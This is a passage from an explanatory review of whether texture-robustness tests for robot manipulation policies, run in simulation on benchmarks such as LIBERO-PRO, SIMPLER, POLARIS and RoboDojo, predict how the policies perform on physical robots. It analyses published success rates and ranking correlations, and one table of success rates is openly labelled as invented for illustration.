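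*SeGo-WAM* withholds raw colour and texture features from its action module and gives it a compressed description of the objects instead. The paper acknowledges that this description may lack fine visual details that a task depends on, such as a small mark that distinguishes two otherwise identical parts. A test that changes only the background would not expose this loss.

### A two-by-two check

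A texture test shows whether a policy acts the same way when only the texture changes. Adding trials with a moved target also shows whether the policy adjusts its actions to the target's position. The evaluator runs the same task in four conditions, combining the training texture or a new one with the target in its usual place or a different one. The invented success rates below, in per cent, show how four kinds of policy might score.

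| Policy | Neither changed | New texture | Target moved | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the target by its shape | 95 | 93 | 90 | 88 |
| Repeats one memorised movement | 95 | 94 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds the target with help from the table's pattern | 95 | 85 | 88 | 40 |
| Uses the scene's appearance to choose a memorised movement | 95 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

On the texture test alone, the policy that repeats one movement looks as good as the one that finds the target, and better than the one that uses the table's pattern. When the target is moved, the policy that uses the table's pattern does better than the one that repeats one movement. The final column is also needed because the third policy copes fairly well with either change alone but not with both together.

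LIBERO-PRO provides real figures for three of the four conditions. Zhang and colleagues list these success rates for the Spatial suite, in per cent.

| Policy | Standard test | New environment | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
| LaST₀ | 98.4 | 29.8 | 10.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 99.2 | 32.8 | 18.2 |

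OpenVLA-OFT scores 89.0% in new environments, which can differ in lighting as well as texture. This is the highest score by a wide margin, but it is not evidence that the policy can find the target, because the policy never succeeds when objects swap places. OpenVLA-OFT also has the highest average over LIBERO-PRO's five kinds of change, 56.6%, because it does very well with altered objects and reworded instructions. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) recommends reading the benchmark's scores separately because each kind of change tests a different ability.

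A success rate of zero still doesn't show whether the gripper went to the old position or narrowly missed the new one. Recording where it closes would settle this:

f = distance the closing point shifts towards the new position / distance the target moved

Suppose the target moves 20 cm. If the closing point shifts by 18 cm, f is 0.9, and the policy is following the target but needs a more accurate grasp. If the closing point shifts by 1 cm, f is 0.05, and the policy is repeating its old movement. Both policies might score zero. Calculating f on the new texture as well would show whether the policy needs the familiar table to locate the target.

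The evaluator has to move the target more than a centimetre or two, since a memorised movement may still succeed after a smaller shift, but keep it within the arm's reach so that the task is not impossible for every policy. A scripted expert that knows the target's position can confirm that the task is still possible. Detecting a large failure takes few episodes, since a policy with no successes in 20 attempts very probably has a true success rate below about 14%.

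When the instruction identifies the target by its texture, swapping the textures of two objects can change which one is the target without moving either. Suppose a striped mug and a plain mug of the same shape stand side by side, and the instruction is to pick up the striped one. If the evaluator swaps their textures, the correct mug is now on the other side. A policy that ignored texture would reach for the same side as before and pick up the wrong mug.

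## Whether results in simulation carry over to physical robots

A company that wants a robot to work on unfamiliar tables could train a policy on simulated textures, hoping that the physical robot will then cope with more tables. It could also score several policies on held-out textures in simulation and choose the one that does best. Evidence that the first use works does not show that the second does, because simulated training data can help a robot even if simulated scores are a poor guide to physical ones. A simulated test is useful for choosing a policy only if it ranks the candidates in roughly the order that a physical test would.

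### Training a physical robot on simulated textures

Chen and colleagues tested the first use with RoboTwin 2.0. They trained the policy RDT to control a physical two-armed robot in four tasks: stacking bowls, handing over a block, picking up a bottle and pressing a bell. They trained one version on 10 real demonstrations, all on a clear table, a second on the same demonstrations plus 1,000 simulated episodes with clutter and random backgrounds and lighting, and a third on only the simulated episodes. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

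| Physical test scene | 10 real demonstrations | Real plus 1,000 simulated | 1,000 simulated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen background, clear table | 29.5 | 43.0 | – |
| Unseen background, clear table | 15.5 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Seen background, cluttered table | 14.0 | 41.5 | – |
| Unseen background, cluttered table | 9.0 | 42.0 | 29.5 |

The third version has no scores for seen backgrounds because it trained on no physical backgrounds.

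With the simulated episodes added, success on unseen backgrounds and a clear table rose from 15.5% to 39.0%, and the drop in success from seen to unseen backgrounds shrank from 14 points to 4. The individual results are all even percentages, which would fit 50 trials each. With that many trials, the rise in success is much too large to be chance, but the change in the drop could be chance. The paper's headline improvement of 367% is for the hardest condition, where success rose from 9% to 42%.

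More importantly, it is unclear how much of the gain came from visual variety. The second version was trained on about a hundred times as many episodes as the first, and its success also rose by 13.5 points on the seen background and clear table, where nothing was new. Training a version on 1,000 simulated episodes of fixed appearance would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. Chen and colleagues included such a control in their simulated pretraining experiment but not here. The episodes also varied in clutter and lighting, and the simulated cameras moved by up to 1 cm to prepare the policy for small calibration errors, so the gain cannot be credited to textures alone.

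The simulation-only version is the best evidence that some of what the model learned in simulation carried over to the physical robot. It trained on no real demonstrations of these tasks, yet on unseen backgrounds it beat the version trained on ten real demonstrations by about 21 percentage points, with or without clutter. However, RDT had already trained on data from other physical robots. Adding the ten real demonstrations to the simulated data made little difference on a clear table but raised success on a cluttered one from 29.5% to 42.0%.

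Adding simulated data lowered success from 36% to 24% for pressing the bell on a clear table with a seen background, a drop that the averages don't show. With clutter, it raised success from 20% to 56%. The simulated scenes were all cluttered, so a nearly empty table may have become the unusual case for this policy.

### COLOSSEUM's physical copies

In 2024, Pumacay and colleagues ran comparable tests in simulation and on a physical robot for four COLOSSEUM tasks, using 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. They trained one PerAct policy in simulation and another on five real demonstrations of each task. They tested each policy in its own setting under every change, with three runs of 10 episodes. The two policies' average success rates differed by 6.7 percentage points with nothing changed and by less than 5 with new table textures.

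R² measures how closely the simulated and physical scores agree. It is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line fitted to the other set accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. R² averaged 0.614 across the changes. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for new background textures, but only between 0.46 and 0.52 for new table textures.

R² can be high even when a new texture does different amounts of harm in the two settings, because the scores come from different tasks, and a task that is hard in simulation is often hard on a robot too. For example, if four tasks have success rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in both settings, and a new table halves the physical rates but leaves the simulated ones unchanged, R² for the new table is 1 even though the simulation did not reproduce the drop. The similar average success rates are therefore better evidence than R² that new tables had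 similar effects in the two settings.

The physical tests used only two alternatives for each factor, such as two table mats. Both policies were PerAct, so the experiment could not show whether simulation ranks different policies correctly.

### Matched and varied scenes in SIMPLER

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) compared policies trained on physical robots by testing them in SIMPLER, a benchmark that simulates those robots' usual test scenes. SIMPLER handles appearance in two ways. The matched version puts a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects, and copies real colours and patterns onto them. The varied version randomises the scene's appearance and averages the results, much as a test on many textures does.

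They used two measures of agreement. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the simulated and physical scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts mistakes in the ranking according to how much they matter:

MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among the policies j that simulation ranks wrongly against i

Here R is the physical success rate. If simulation ranks a policy correctly against all the others, that policy contributes zero.

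For example, three policies might succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of physical trials. If simulation swaps the second and third in its ranking, which differ by only 5 points, MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the first and second instead, MMRV is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) / 3, or 0.20. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same in both cases. Neither r nor MMRV requires simulated and physical success rates to match, so a simulation could halve every policy's success rate and still get a perfect result on both.

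Li and colleagues scored six policies on three kinds of task with a Google robot.

| Task | r, matched | r, varied | MMRV, matched | MMRV, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a can | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.031 | 0.084 |
| Moving an object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Opening and closing drawers | 0.942 | 0.486 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.778 | 0.056 | 0.143 |

The matched scenes were the better predictor of physical results on average, but most of the difference came from the drawer tasks. Three of the six policies were also checkpoints of one model, RT-1, saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any reasonable test would rank the first checkpoint below the last, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

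The comparison also puts the varied scenes at a slight disadvantage, because a test on many tables estimates how a policy does on tables in general, while the physical scores came from the robots' standard test scenes. A better check would compare the varied simulated score with physical success on many different tables.

Li and colleagues came closer to that in a second experiment, in which they changed the table both in simulation and in the physical robot's setup. They used two versions of RT-1, one trained with altered images and one trained without them.

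| New table surface | Physical drop | Simulated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 4% | 2% |
| Pattern | 25% | 24% |

The results agree closely on the effect of texture itself. But they come from two closely related policies and only two variations of each factor, so the agreement may not hold for other policies or surfaces.

Li and colleagues also used the simulator to predict which policies would be more sensitive to the physical arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base, another policy, never succeeded when the arm had its default texture, but succeeded in 29.3% of episodes with one of the matched textures. RT-1-X was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When they covered the physical arm in gift-wrapping paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

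### Newer policies and reconstructed scenes

SIMPLER's pasted photographs work only with a fixed camera, but most current policies also use a moving one on the wrist. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues solved this by reconstructing whole scenes in 3D from short videos. They compared five policies in six scenes, with 20 physical trials per policy in each scene, and found an average correlation of r = 0.83 between simulated and physical results.

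The same study suggests that LIBERO scores can be a poor guide to performance on physical robots. After training on LIBERO's demonstrations, nearly all of the five policies scored between 90% and 95% on the benchmark, although their physical performance ranged from poor to good.

For the POLARIS result, Jain and colleagues first gave every policy a short round of training that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so the policies tested in simulation differed slightly from those run on the robot. Without this training, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies reliably. With it, even scenes stripped of their textures gave a reasonable correlation, though a weaker one than the realistic scenes did.

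Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, used 120 simulated tasks to test policies trained on physical robot data. They compared the results with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark that rates policies on physical robots. Four policies had scores in both. Their simulated success rates were 28.0% for π0.5, 15.5% for π0-FAST, 5.0% for π0 and 3.4% for a policy built on the image-and-text model PaliGemma. The four ranked in the same order on RoboArena, giving a Spearman's rank correlation of 1.00. Pearson's r, which also reflects the gaps between scores, was 0.68.

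Yang and colleagues also varied the scenery in two simple tasks that involved putting a banana in a bowl. With four different table textures, π0.5 succeeded in 87.5% of episodes, π0-FAST in 60.0% and π0 in 22.5%. With ten different backgrounds, the figures were 85%, 70% and 25%. The paper reports that these changes lowered success by under 5%. But the team ran no matching physical test with new tables, so the agreement with RoboArena applies to general performance and not to robustness to texture.

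### How little four policies can prove

Four policies can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a simulated test unrelated to physical performance has a 1 in 24 chance of reproducing the physical ranking exactly. A two-sided test also counts a complete reversal, which raises the probability to 2 in 24, or 8.3%. Even a perfect match between rankings of four policies therefore misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

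| Number of policies | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match or reversal | Chance if one neighbouring pair may be swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8.3% | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

RoboLab's Pearson correlation of 0.68 is even weaker evidence. With only four policies, if the two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every value of r between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and a value at least as far from zero as 0.68 would occur 32% of the time. POLARIS also compared its scores with RoboArena's and found an r of 0.98. A value at least that far from zero would occur only 2% of the time, but POLARIS appears to have used the same four policies, so the two studies are not independent confirmations.

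Three of the four policies are also successive models from one company, Physical Intelligence. A test that merely gave newer models higher scores would put those three in the right order. The evidence would be more convincing if it covered more policies from different developers, including some that do well on a familiar table and badly on a new one.

### Ten policies in RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 30 policies in simulation and 10 of them on physical robots, with 180 physical trials per policy. Twelve of the 42 simulated tasks have both standard and randomised scenes. The randomised scenes change the background, lighting, clutter and target objects together. The training data came mostly from standard scenes but included 100 simple episodes in randomised scenes.

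Most policies scored far lower in the randomised scenes than in the standard ones. On a 100-point scale that includes partial credit, π0.5 scored 20.9 in standard scenes and 5.8 in randomised ones. It also had the highest score on the physical robots, 22.9. The rest of the ranking changed more between simulation and the physical robots. InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth of the ten to second, while StarVLA-α fell from fourth to eighth.

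The published scores make it possible to calculate how well different simulated rankings match the physical one.

| Simulated ranking of the ten policies | Spearman correlation with physical ranking |
|---|---|
| Average over all five groups of tasks | 0.58 |
| Score in standard scenes | 0.70 |
| Score in randomised scenes | 0.76 |
| Share of the score lost in randomised scenes, smallest first | 0.54 |

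With ten policies, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to pass the 5% threshold, so scores in both kinds of scene have some predictive value. The correlation was 0.06 higher for randomised scenes, but a difference that small means very little with so few policies. Seven of the ten policies scored less than 1 out of 100 in randomised scenes, so much of the order among those seven is probably noise.

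The relative drop was the weakest predictor of the four. GalaxeaVLA lost 96% of its score in randomised scenes and still came third on the physical robots. For someone choosing a policy, its score in those scenes would have been a better guide than the size of the drop.

RoboDojo's physical tasks are deliberately not copies of its simulated ones, and its physical tests used three types of robot while its simulation used one, so the two sets of results were never likely to match perfectly. The correlations between them are better evidence of general ability than of any single factor, and no score in the benchmark isolates texture.

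### Why a simulated texture test may mislead

A texture in a simulator is usually an image on a smooth surface. The image can show a scratch or a wet patch, but a painted puddle will not reflect the moving arm. Renderers can add shine and reflections, although many benchmarks use only simple versions. Real cameras also add noise and blur, and they adjust exposure automatically, so a white tablecloth can darken the whole picture, including the objects on the table.

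Small visual differences like these can matter a great deal. Jain and colleagues ran experiments that separated visual errors from errors in the simulated physics, and the visual errors did more damage. They suspect slight differences in lighting, flaws in the reconstructed surfaces and missing shadows between objects. Matching only part of a scene's appearance can also be worse than matching none of it. In SIMPLER's drawer tasks, the average difference between simulated and physical success rates was 27 points with no matching, 33 with only the drawer and arm matched, and 14 with the background matched as well. A benchmark that changes the texture of one surface and leaves the rest alone could create a similar mismatch.

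Changing a real surface changes more than its appearance. A rubber mat raises every object by a few millimetres and stops a can from sliding when the gripper nudges it. A glass table lets the can slide further. A pale cloth reflects more light onto the objects than a dark one. A policy could pass a simulated test with a rubber texture but fail on a real rubber mat because it closes the gripper at the wrong height.

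These mechanical differences may distort predictions of a policy's success rate more than comparisons between policies. When Jain and colleagues randomly varied friction and mass by up to 20% in their simulations, and the robot's control settings by up to 10%, every policy did worse, but the correlation with physical results stayed at 0.76 or above.

Simulation can overestimate or underestimate how well a policy will work on a physical robot. A simulator that leaves out reflections makes tasks on a glossy table too easy. One that renders the robot's arm unrealistically can make a sound policy perform very poorly, as happened to Octo-Base with the default arm texture.

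### What a simulator can separate

Defenders of simulated tests reply that physical tests mix causes that a simulator can separate. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 physical trials of each of three policies on ten tasks. The average progress score, out of 100, was 59.6 in familiar conditions, 53.5 with changed objects or appearances, 45.3 with changed positions or movements, and 40.2 with both. Position mattered more than appearance, as it did in LIBERO-Plus. But the changes of appearance included colour, material, size and texture, and in one task they were new combinations of objects. The 6-point loss therefore doesn't show the effect of a new texture on its own, which a simulator can measure by changing only the texture.

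The reply is sound, but it establishes a cause only within the simulator. A policy might fail because of how the renderer draws marble, yet work well on a real marble worktop. The two kinds of test therefore work best in sequence, as in the gift-wrap experiment, where simulation suggested a specific weakness and a small physical test checked it. Ding and colleagues similarly used 1,500 physical trials to check a weakness and its remedy, both of which they had also tested in simulation.

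To show that a simulated texture score predicts physical robustness to texture, researchers would need to measure both for the same policies. Six policies could each run 50 physical episodes on a familiar table and five on each of ten new ones, for a total of 600 trials, the same number that Jain and colleagues ran for POLARIS. Each policy's measured drop in success rate would be uncertain by up to about 20 percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between tables. That would be too imprecise to rank similar policies, but precise enough to distinguish one that loses 5 points on new tables from one that loses 60.
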